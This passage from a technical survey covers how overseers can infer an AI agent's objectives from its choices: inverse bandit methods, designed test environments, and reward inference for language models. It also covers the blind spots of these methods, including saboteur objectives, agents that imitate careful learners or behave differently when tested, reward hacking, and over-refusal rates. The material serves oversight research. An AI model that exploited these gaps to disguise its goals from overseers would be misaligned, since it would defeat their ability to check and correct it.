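where μ_a is its current estimate of the option's average reward, σ_a is its uncertainty about that estimate, v is an increasing function and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An observer who knows the probabilities can work backwards to the gaps between the agent's estimates. The uncertainties depend only on the agent's starting uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and how often it has tried each option. The method assumes that the observer knows the first two and can count the tries.

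Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve and the agent picks option A 80 per cent of the time and option B 20 per cent. If its uncertainty is 0.1 about A and 0.2 about B, the gap is 0.84 × (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.25. At 80.9 per cent the gap would be 0.26, so an error of 0.9 percentage points barely changes the estimate. But when the agent nearly always picks A, an error of the same size, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.93. The observer therefore has to rely on the period when the agent is still undecided.

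An observer cannot tell from a single choice how likely the agent was to make it. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use agents that update their estimates only after a batch of choices, so the observer can estimate the probabilities by counting how often the agent picks each option within a batch. In their simulations the batches contained 500 to 2,000 choices. Larger batches make the observer's estimates more accurate but slow the agent's learning. An overseer who could restart an AI many times from the same saved state could estimate the probabilities without slowing its learning.

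The error stays small if the agent's choices are close to those of some learner in the family, so the observer does not need to know the exact algorithm. The method recovers the gaps the agent believes in, which may differ from the true ones, but an overseer needs the believed gaps to predict the agent's next choices.

### Which tests a doctor orders and when she stops

An agent that runs tests before one final decision also reveals how it weighs different considerations. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, infer these weights from which tests a decision-maker orders, when they stop and what they decide. They use medical examples, in which a doctor orders tests one at a time and then makes a diagnosis. The method assumes that the doctor tries to minimise a loss with three parts:

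- an accuracy weight, if the diagnosis is wrong
- a deadline weight, if a complication comes before the diagnosis
- for each test, its cost multiplied by a cost weight

The accuracy and deadline weights can depend on the disease, and the cost weights can depend on the test. Each test also has its own risk of causing a complication, so the most informative test is not always the best choice.

In one example, a doctor checks whether a patient has a condition that would complicate surgery. Her accuracy weights are 0.75 for missing the condition and 0.25 for a false alarm. If p is the probability of the condition, her expected loss is 0.75p if she declares the patient clear and 0.25(1 − p) if she declares the condition present. These are equal at p = 0.25, so an observer who sees her decisions switch at that probability can infer that she minds a miss three times as much as a false alarm.

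The point at which she stops testing shows how much she cares about accuracy compared with avoiding tests. At p = 0.25, either diagnosis has an expected loss of about 0.19, so she would accept up to that much extra loss to get a perfect, risk-free test. If both accuracy weights were twice as large, she would still switch diagnoses at p = 0.25, but she would accept twice as much extra loss for the test.

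Jarrett and van der Schaar estimate the weights by applying Bayes' rule to many possible combinations, much as the model of the hungry student did with desires and beliefs. After 300 simulated cases, the most probable accuracy weights matched the true ones.

They also simulated a hospital that secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The method gave the favoured test a lower cost weight when applied to 300 of that hospital's cases. It gave the two tests about the same weight when applied to 1,000 cases from other hospitals, which had no such bias. An overseer could check in the same way whether an AI prefers one source of information for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

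Jarrett and van der Schaar do not claim to find out how the doctor thinks. They applied their method, which assumes that the doctor plans the whole sequence of tests optimally, to a simulated doctor who looked only one test ahead. They still found that she acted as though one disease mattered more than another, which matched the difference they had built into her decision thresholds. But if a doctor chose tests at random, the weights inferred from her choices would mean nothing.

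The method assumes that the observer knows the accuracy and risk of each test and the doctor's initial beliefs. Suppose she minds a miss three times as much as a false alarm. If the odds she gives to the condition are twice what the observer assumes, the observer will conclude that she minds a miss six times as much. Her initial beliefs also have to vary between patients. They varied widely in the simulations, and Jarrett and van der Schaar warn that using the same prior for every patient may not give enough variation to estimate the weights.

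The size of the weights also trades off against the randomness of the choices. Multiplying every weight by ten has no effect on behaviour if the doctor is also ten times less sensitive to differences in loss. Jarrett and van der Schaar therefore interpret only the relative weights and report a range of combinations that fit.

### Priorities that shift during learning

A decision-maker's priorities may change during the period on record. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studied how American doctors decided which patients should receive donated livers between 1995 and 2020. In a contextual bandit, the options have features that differ from one decision to the next. Here each option is a patient on the waiting list, with eight features such as age and blood-test results. In the model, the reward from a match is a weighted sum of these features. The doctors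 don't know the right weights, so they act on their current beliefs about them, which they revise as they see results. The observer sees the patients and the choices, but not the rewards or the doctors' beliefs.

One version of the method assumes that the doctors use Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that their beliefs change smoothly. Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth version to the liver data. In 2000, the least important features were creatinine, which reflects kidney function, and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Both became much more important over the following years, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015.

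The method used no information about policy changes, but these shifts match several of them. In 2002 a new score for ranking patients gave INR and creatinine the most weight. Doctors then made more and more exceptions to the score, until exceptions were capped in 2015. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest possible reasons, but the choices alone do not establish which is right. They also do not establish whether doctors came to believe that the score predicted good results or merely followed the rules.

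Simulated doctors allowed a more direct test, because the researchers knew what each one believed. They compared their two versions with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes fixed priorities, and with the same method applied separately to five periods:

| Simulated doctor | Bayes version | Smooth version | Fixed priorities | Five separate periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by Bayes' rule and samples from beliefs | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
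| Changes priorities suddenly | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The figures are average errors in the estimated beliefs. The new methods did best overall, although for the doctor who forgot, they barely improved on fixed priorities. Dividing the record into periods made the errors larger because each period then had less data and the method ignored what the periods had in common.

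*IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a faster method for agents that update in batches, and the method can also learn from a novice's record. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), Guha, James and colleagues point out that Hüyük and colleagues' methods work well in tests but have no proof that the estimates approach the truth as the record grows. They prove such a result for a simpler case, in which the options and their features stay the same and the agent uses a known elimination algorithm.

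The method's error shrinks as the record gets longer, at a rate that depends on the geometry of the options. In the best case, a record a hundred times longer reduces the upper bound on the error to about a tenth, but the improvement is smaller with less favourable options. In a test based on film ratings, the method estimated a user's tastes from the films a recommender system chose to show, without using data on how the user responded.

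### Why the earlier ambiguities still apply

These methods measure strengths of preference that can't be determined from single decisions, but only because they assume more about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. An inverse bandit method fixes the planner by specifying how the agent learns. That assumption also fixes the scale of the estimated rewards, because the confidence widths are in units of reward. An agent with rewards and confidence widths both ten times larger would make exactly the same choices.

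Knowing how the agent learns can also keep an overseer from confusing its beliefs with its payoffs. The pessimistic release agent looked careful because it expected too many flaws. An elimination learner with the same payoffs would judge each procedure by its actual results rather than by a prior. Its gaps would be 0.12 for untested releases and 1.62 for holding, unlike the careful agent's 0.94 and 0.44. The confusion would return if the agent began with strong expectations and gave them weight.

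The estimate depends as much on the assumed form of the objective as on the assumed algorithm. Jarrett and van der Schaar's loss can only penalize wrong diagnoses, so no choice of weights describes a saboteur who wants them. The calculation of c above assumes that holding the update has a value of zero whether or not the update is flawed. Careful and reversed release agents would drop the less useful tests at the same rate, so an overseer who saw only which test the agent ran could not tell them apart.

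The agent must also really be learning. A bold agent that already knew testing was best could imitate a careful learner by giving up untested releases after 83 tries and giving up holding after 381. This would lower its total payoff by about 213 over the 10,000 rounds, compared with about 706 for a bold agent that had to learn that testing was best.

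## Choosing situations that tell rival objectives apart

An overseer who only watches an agent's ordinary work may wait a long time for a case in which rival objectives lead to different behaviour. If the overseer can set which questions are available, what the agent gives up to ask each one, and the environment, they can create such a case. To do so, the overseer lists the rival objectives, works out what an agent with each of them would ask in every available situation, and chooses the situation where those predictions differ most.

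### One choice between two questions

Suppose the rivals are the careful and bold objectives, and the agent has an update with x = 0.4. As before, a question is worth something only if its answers fall on both sides of a belief at which the best action changes, which is 0.2 for the careful agent and 0.5 for the bold one. The overseer therefore wants one question whose answers lie on both sides of 0.5 but not of 0.2, and another whose answers lie on both sides of 0.2 but not of 0.5:

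| Question | x after each answer, and its chance | Worth to careful | Worth to bold | Worth to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 (5/6) or 0.9 (1/6) | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 (1/7) or 0.45 (6/7) | 0.071 | 0 | 0.071 |

If the bold agent asks no question, it releases the update and expects a payoff of 0.2. If it asks P, it releases at 0.3 and holds at 0.9, which raises its expected payoff by 0.133 to 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.333. The careful agent would hold after either answer to P. If the careful agent asks Q, it releases at 0.1 and gains 1/7 × 0.5 = 0.071, while the bold agent would release after either answer.

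P could be a scan that rarely flags an update but is usually correct when it does. Out of 60 updates, 24 of them flawed, it flags 9 flawed ones and 1 sound one. Q could be a strict certificate that few updates receive. Out of 70 updates, 28 of them flawed, 9 sound ones and 1 flawed one receive it.

The overseer now lets the agent buy at most one of the questions, at a price of 0.05. A careful agent buys Q and a bold agent buys P. At a price of 0.1, the bold agent would still buy P, but the careful agent would buy nothing. Buying nothing is weaker evidence, because an agent that had overlooked the menu would do the same.

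The overseer doesn't need to know the agent's prior exactly. With these two tests at 0.05, careful and bold agents make different choices as long as x is between about 0.25 and 0.46. But the earlier pessimistic agent starts at x = 0.8, gains 3 from a sound release and loses 2 from a flawed one. It values both tests exactly as the careful agent does, so it would also buy Q. The overseer should therefore still tell the agent how common flaws are.

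The choice also gives the overseer information about objectives between and beyond these two. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a sound release and loses c from a flawed one. At x = 0.4, it buys P when c is between about 0.44 and 1.9, Q when c is between about 1.9 and 5.5, and neither otherwise. The overseer can then design another pair of questions to split whichever range remains.

The careful agent and the reversed agent both ask Q, and no other menu of questions would tell them apart. An overseer can distinguish them only by what they do after the answer. If the update earns the certificate, the careful agent releases the update and the reversed agent withholds it.

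### Measuring how much a situation would reveal

Real agents are less consistent than this, so the overseer needs a way to compare situations that separate the rivals only some of the time. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the expected information gain, which is the average of

log₂ [P(behaviour | objective) / P(behaviour)]

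over the objectives the observer considers possible and the behaviour each would produce. Suppose the overseer thinks careful and bold are equally likely, and each agent picks its better question 90 per cent of the time. The choice between P and Q then has an expected gain of 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the matter. Two choices of Q in a row would raise the probability of the careful objective from 50 to about 99 per cent. A free test that both agents always run has an expected gain of zero.

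Choosing situations where the agent's behaviour is hard to predict can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues tested such a rule on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action in jail has the same result, so a noisy expert acts at random there. The rule repeatedly selected jail as the starting point for demonstrations, which revealed nothing about the expert's objective. An overseer would make the same mistake by offering the agent two worthless tests and studying which it picked. Using expected information gain avoids this because the behaviour would be random in the same way under every rival objective.

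Bajgar and colleagues also found that one long demonstration was more informative than a single decision, but less informative than the same number of decisions each made in a separately chosen state. Many short cases may therefore be better than a few long ones if each case takes an overseer little effort to set up.

An overseer need not test for differences in an objective that could never affect what the agent does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the environment where the best plan under current beliefs about the reward would lose the most, on average, compared with plans made by someone who knew the reward. If an observer thinks the careful and bold objectives are equally likely and can only show the agent untested updates, this rule picks x = 2/7, or about 0.29. At that value, releasing would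 lose as much under the careful objective as holding would under the bold one. At x = 0.6, holding is best under both objectives, so the observer's plan would lose nothing.

In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze. Someone who only ever watched the expert in the same maze would never learn about the other two. A program that moved the walls after each demonstration found all three goals and most of the dangerous squares.

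Environments that tell rival objectives apart may be rare in ordinary work. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls an environment "distinguishing" if an agent with the intended objective and one with a similar but wrong objective would act differently in it. The researchers had an adversary choose training environments in which the agent would fall far short of the best possible result. In nearly all their experiments, the adversary chose distinguishing environments more often than random sampling did. In one game, agents trained this way learned the intended objective even though only 1 per cent of environments in the underlying distribution were distinguishing. An overseer could use the same kind of search to find test environments.

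The best test may also be counterintuitive. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) reports a computer search for the reward probabilities that would best distinguish several models of how people choose among three options. The resulting probabilities were about 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block of trials and 1, 1 and 0 in the other. The researchers had not expected such extreme values to help, but in simulations these designs identified the right model considerably more often than the baseline designs.

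### Recovering a reward by changing the environment

When the agent acts over many steps, the overseer can also change what the agent's actions lead to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, lead to the same behaviour in every environment, and Amin and Singh regard these as one objective written in different units. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environments tried so far, and new environments can separate them.

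In one maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square X. It may care only about X, or it may also like a square Y that lies on the way. If the walls are moved so that X is at least 11 steps away and Y is at most 4, the agent goes to Y, which shows that it likes Y too. This also lets the observer compare the two rewards.

Amin and Singh then asked how many environments an observer would need if they could make any action lead anywhere. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, that it isn't the same everywhere, and that the observer sees the agent's whole policy, which is optimal. Their algorithm has two stages:

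1. It finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each, one to stay and one to move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. It measures every other state against those two. In each state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If it gambles, the observer raises α in the next environment, and if it stays, the observer lowers α. Each environment halves the remaining range for every state at once.

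With 1,024 states, this takes 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to locate every other state's reward to within 1/128 of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of states and the permitted error. This recovers the reward up to its scale and an added constant, which no amount of behaviour could determine.

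This procedure rules out shaping terms because they depend on where actions lead. Extra reward in one state can cancel a loss in the next only if the agent has to pass through both, so the two no longer cancel once the observer lets the agent stay in either state for good.

An overseer may find it easier to change rewards than to change where actions lead. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) keeps the environment fixed and adds a known reward to each state. The agent can stay where it is or move to a reference state worth 0, and it stays if its own reward for the state plus the added one is above 0. If the agent's unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight such tasks narrow each to a range less than 0.01 wide, however many states there are. As before, the difficulty is that the overseer has to know what the added reward is worth to the agent.

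If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may be unable to identify the reward, because the tasks may all be alike. Amin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. A learner acting on a person's behalf makes only a limited number of serious mistakes if, after each one, it sees what the person would have done.

### When only some environments are available

Most overseers can only choose from a limited set of environments, and for them Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. At each step, the overseer picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does. This is nearly as good as planning the whole series in advance, because an environment never rules out more rewards later than it would now. With at most about 4.6n environments, the greedy rule comes within one percentage point of the share of rewards that the best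 possible strategy would rule out with n.

They tested the rule on mazes of 100 squares, one with a reward of 10, five with a reward of 1 and the rest with none. The figures are the largest error in any square's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations:

| How the observer chose mazes | Error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best of the settings tried | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes at random, by the better of two methods | 0.97 |
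| 16 mazes by the greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes by the greedy rule | 0.27 |

The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because new mazes were too similar to earlier ones.

An overseer who only wants to check one stated objective may need fewer environments. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that two specially built environments are enough to determine whether a rational agent will do nearly as well as possible, by the tester's reward function, in every environment with the same states. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's whole policy in both test environments. In practice a tester usually sees single actions, and a correct action doesn't prove that the agent is aligned, because the agent might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

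### Two environments, or two discount factors

Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues let them depend on the action as well, which gives potential shaping more room. They study noisy agents and show that, in a single environment, an observer can choose any value function V and find exactly one reward that fits both it and the agent's behaviour:

r(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a | s) + V(s) − β × the expected V of the next state

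Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ is how strongly it favours better actions. The terms with V are the shaping, and they differ between environments because they depend on the discount factor β and the probability of each next state. If the agent has the same reward in two environments, the observer gets two equations for the same r, and most choices of V satisfy only one of them.

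The release agent provides an example. Suppose the overseer knows everything about its careful objective except how much of the reward for a good release it gets early, when it runs the test. Let φ be the score of the state "passed". The average reward for testing is then −0.1 + 0.45φ, and the rewards for both actions after a pass are lower by φ. On a project where half of the updates pass, testing is worth 0.125 more than holding for every φ. If only 10 per cent pass, and a pass still leaves x at 0.1, the difference becomes

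−0.1 + 0.45φ + 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.5 − φ) = −0.055 + 0.36φ

The overseer can work out this difference from how often the noisy agent tests, and then solve for φ. The overseer could also keep the first project and change the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.3, which would make the difference −0.025 + 0.3φ.

Cao and colleagues prove that an overseer can identify the reward up to a constant by observing the agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the behavior of an agent whose task never ends. Unlike in Amin and Singh's result, the overseer can also identify the reward's scale, because it knows λ and can compare the size of the rewards with the amount of noise.

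The result requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution over next states. The overseer must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested pairs of discount factors in a toy example and found, for every pair, a reward that reproduced the behaviour of two experts. About 40 per cent of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks.

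### Checking a set of environments in advance

An overseer can check whether a set of environments differs enough to identify the agent's reward before watching the agent act. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a calculation. Suppose there are 10 states, 3 actions and 2 environments. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives 30 equations, one for each state-action pair. There are 20 unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. One constant always remains undetermined, so at most 19 equations can be independent, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 19 are.

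In general, with |S| states, the matrix of equations must have rank 2|S| − 1 for two environments and 3|S| − 1 for three. The matrix contains only discount factors and the chances of moving between states, which the overseer can know in advance. Two grids of 100 squares met this rank condition even though their only difference was that a random move replaced the agent's chosen move 20 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other.

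If the agent can't influence a variable, such as the weather or the stock market, in any of the environments, its behaviour never fully reveals how the reward depends on that variable, however many environments the overseer uses. An agent that can only test, release or hold an update can't influence whether the update is sound, so the overseer could not detect the agent that gets 10 whenever an update is flawed.

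The overseer may still be able to predict what the agent will do in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when watching the agent there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The wind's direction was part of the state and the agent couldn't affect it, so the reward was not identifiable. But after watching experts under four wind patterns, the researchers could find the best policy for a new pattern, and watching more experts didn't help.

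Limiting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a company's investment decisions, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

### Environments that differ too little

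Passing the rank check is enough if the overseer knows the agent's policy perfectly, but an overseer has only a finite record. In the release example, suppose the overseer's estimate of the difference between testing and holding is off by 0.01. If 10 per cent of updates pass on the second project, the estimate of φ is off by 0.01/0.36, or about 0.03. If 45 per cent pass, the two projects are nearly alike, so the divisor falls to 0.045 and the error grows to about 0.22.

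Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can turn out for an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in one of two states. The agent's actions have no effect on its next state in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second. The two environments pass the rank check, but the exact opposite of the true reward also fits the agent's behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can control its movement, an agent trained on that opposite reward scores very badly on the true reward.

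They replace the yes-or-no check with an angle that measures how different the shaping terms are in the two environments. The guaranteed limit on the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half that angle. When the angle is small, halving it makes the limit about four times as large. Their experiments on windy grids, where the wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, agreed with this: stronger winds made the angle larger and the recovered reward more accurate.

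### Rivals missing from the list

These designs can only separate objectives that the overseer has thought of or that the assumed form of the reward allows. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes a classic rule for choosing between scientific models, which is to measure next where the two best-fitting models disagree most. The rule assumes that one of the models is correct. If none is, the result may still favour one of them. For example, an overseer who considered only careful and bold agents would take a reversed agent's choice of Q as a sign of care.

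A decoy question can reveal some omissions from the overseer's model. Suppose the overseer adds a question R that moves x from 0.4 to 0.35 or 0.45 with equal probability, at the same price as P and Q. R is worth nothing to the careful, bold and reversed agents. It would be worth something to an agent with a penalty c between about 1.2 and 1.9, but that agent would gain more from P. If the agent buys R, no value of c explains its choice, and the overseer should look for curiosity, a mistaken belief or an action missing from the model. The overseer should also vary the order of the questions in case the agent takes whichever comes first.

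### Objectives that change between situations

The results for several environments assume that the agent has the same reward in all of them. This may not hold for an AI that receives new instructions with each environment. Cao and colleagues' equations offer a partial check, because they may have no solution if the reward changes. Suppose an agent values releasing over holding by 0.5 after a pass on one project and by 0.8 on another, with x at 0.1 both times. The careful objective gives 0.5 and the bold objective gives 0.8, but no single reward gives both. With a finite record, the equations never match exactly, so the overseer has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. The overseer can also repeat the first situation at the end of the series to see whether the agent has changed.

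Neither check detects an objective that depends on something the tests never vary, such as the earlier objective that is reversed only for security patches. The checks also fail to detect a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### Test environments without the decisive actions

Overseers have good reason to remove dangerous actions from a test environment, but rival objectives may differ only on those actions. Amin and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which every action leads to the same outcome and behaviour reveals nothing. Similarly, if the agent can't edit code in the test environment, its behaviour there doesn't reveal whether it wants updates to be flawed. With the rank check, the overseer can see in advance that the tests will leave some questions unanswered.

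One remedy is to offer the edit action and discard whatever the agent writes, which works only if the agent believes that its edits will take effect. Another is to let it edit a practice program that nobody uses, which works only if its objective covers that program. An agent that gets 10 only for flaws in software people rely on has no reason to add flaws to a practice program, so it would behave there exactly as a careful agent does.

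## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text, and a program carries out part of that text as actions, such as searching the web or running a test. Its developers train it without specifying a utility function, so it may have no single objective for an overseer to find. Researchers have inferred rewards from language models' answers, but most who have studied what the models look up have not investigated the models' objectives.

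### Whether there is an objective to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure what a system aims at. They start from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, which treats a system as directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function predicts its decisions. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze wants the cheese, unlike a mouse that wanders at random. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the two mice behave alike. The release agent that got 10 for flawed updates raised the same difficulty, because it could not yet affect whether an update was flawed.

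A harder problem is how finely to describe the objective. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or to have something for later. An overseer can always add another condition to the description, and if that condition never varies in the record, the record will fit the description with or without it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not settle which objective it pursues, because two systems can pursue the same objective in very different ways internally. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since networks that compute the same thing can have very different weights. The studies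 of internal states described below use activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, and recover much more information.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual models contain only one agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that walks away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To interpret the move, an observer has to work out what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An AI that adapts its questions to what its overseer will think of them presents the same difficulty.

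One reply is that an objective can be a useful summary of behaviour even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the summary only where it is appropriate. A useful summary may be enough for an overseer. An overseer who calls the release agent bold predicts, among other things, that it will release an untested update at x = 0.3. If such predictions keep coming true in new cases, the description is useful. If the agent is careful with ordinary updates and reckless with security patches, the overseer needs two summaries, or may find that no short summary works. Experiments can then test whether the agent has one stable objective.

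The summary should also distinguish an agent's objective from how much effort it puts into achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. The researchers estimate those capabilities from subtasks, then measure how fully the model uses them on a larger task, which may require gathering information. A model that takes one measurement and guesses, when it could take many careful ones, looks like an agent with the bold objective, but it may make as little effort on every task.

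### Inferring rewards from a model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They usually train the reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Someone who cannot see the reward model can try to reconstruct it from how training changed the language model's answers. Researchers have tested this in cases where they knew the true reward.

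For *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues used seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In the main experiment they trained models to avoid toxic language, with an existing toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then collected answers to the same prompts from each model before and after training. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the trained model's answer is the better of the two with probability

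1 / (1 + exp(−α × [reward of the trained model's answer − reward of the other answer]))

The number α sets how consistently the trained model gives the better answer. The method returns a probability distribution over possible weights, so an auditor can see how much remains uncertain. The researchers divided the pairs of answers into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

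The distribution narrowed with every round. To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers used the inferred rewards to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The method's uncertainty was also higher for texts unlike its training data, so an auditor would know not to rely on the inferred reward there. On a separate test of helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the preferred answer about 73 per cent of the time.

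A narrow distribution can still favor the wrong objectives. Here it covered only weighted sums of the chosen features, so it gave no probability to an objective such as avoiding toxicity only when someone might be checking. Bou and colleagues also report that five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than a single round. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data are processed in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the method's approximations rather than from better evidence.

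*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to "failures", pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They used 20,000 pairs for each of several models with 135 to 410 million parameters. When they retrained a model on the inferred reward, about 6 per cent of its answers were toxic, compared with 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the true reward.

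They also prove that failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, because the preferred answer in a failed pair must outscore the other by a larger margin. But for the weighted sums in their proof, multiplying the reward by a large enough number meets any such margin. Apart from borderline cases, the larger margin therefore rules out only scaled-down versions of rewards that still fit. Any real gain must come from how the program searches among the remaining rewards.

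Their results for the 410-million-parameter model also show that a reward can predict well without being close to the true one:

| Method (maximum-entropy versions) | Ability to rank answers by toxicity (1 is perfect) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found using true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found using the inferred reward alone | 0.922 | 0.822 |

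The last version ranked answers best but was furthest from the true reward, although its distance is given as the smallest in the accompanying text. An overseer normally has no true labels, so they would have to use something like this version and could not detect its larger error from how well it predicts.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used inferred rewards to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers did not want, such as padding its answers. They trained a program to pick out which of five answers came from Llama-2-7B after RLHF, when the other four came from the same model before RLHF. In their model of RLHF, the reward for an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of how many times more likely training made that answer, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. For any change in behaviour, some reward of this form fits,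 much like the trivial reward that Rawat and Rust describe, so a good fit alone would prove little.

Beigi and colleagues therefore compared the inferred rewards with five known reward models. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. When GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with the originals', it chose the new ones 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the two sets of answers were hard to tell apart.

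They then split the inferred reward into many features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking. For answers that were too long, these included repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. In random pairs of one hacked and one sound answer, the combined strength of these features was higher for the hacked answer 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. The original reward score distinguished the two 68 to 72 per cent of the time. Penalising the features during further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, without reducing refusals of harmful ones. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated, because it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples.

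### Replacing answers with questions

These studies all treat a prompt and its answer as a single decision. The model learns nothing between the two, so the value of information plays no part. *From Search to Decision* (2026) instead describes information-seeking as a series of actions, each chosen in light of the task, the earlier actions and their results. To apply the methods to an agent's questions, an overseer would need to log this history and, as before, the agent's alternatives and their costs.

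The formula from *The Alignment Auditor* could then compare questions, with the value of each question replacing the reward for each answer. Take the earlier choice between questions P and Q at x = 0.4, with equal prices. Q is worth 0.071 more than P to a careful agent, and P is worth 0.133 more than Q to a bold one. If α is 20, a careful agent picks Q 81 per cent of the time and a bold agent 6.5 per cent, so a single choice of Q multiplies the odds of the careful objective over the bold one by about 12. An agent with the reversed objective would also pick Q 81 per cent of the time.

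This calculation requires an estimate of the agent's belief x, which the studies of answers did not need. Validating the method would also require training language models on known objectives, as the researchers above did with toxicity, in tasks where the models have to ask questions. The test would be most useful if it included both a careful model and a reversed one.

### How agents choose what to look up

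If an agent follows the rule in *Value of Information*, for example when booking flights, an overseer can read the utilities directly from its calculation. Most language-model agents contain no such calculation, and recent studies suggest that the questions they ask depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 language models the same 142 short arguments and 71 topics, and asked whether each argument was worth pursuing for someone interested in each topic. They used the probability a model gave to answering "yes" as its score. The models' scores mostly correlated with each other at 0.2 to 0.6. In simulated interviews, the models had to learn a participant's views on controversial topics, choosing one of seven possible views to ask about at each of 100 steps. One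 model changed topic on 56 per cent of steps and covered about 45 topics, while another changed topic on 30 per cent and covered 23.

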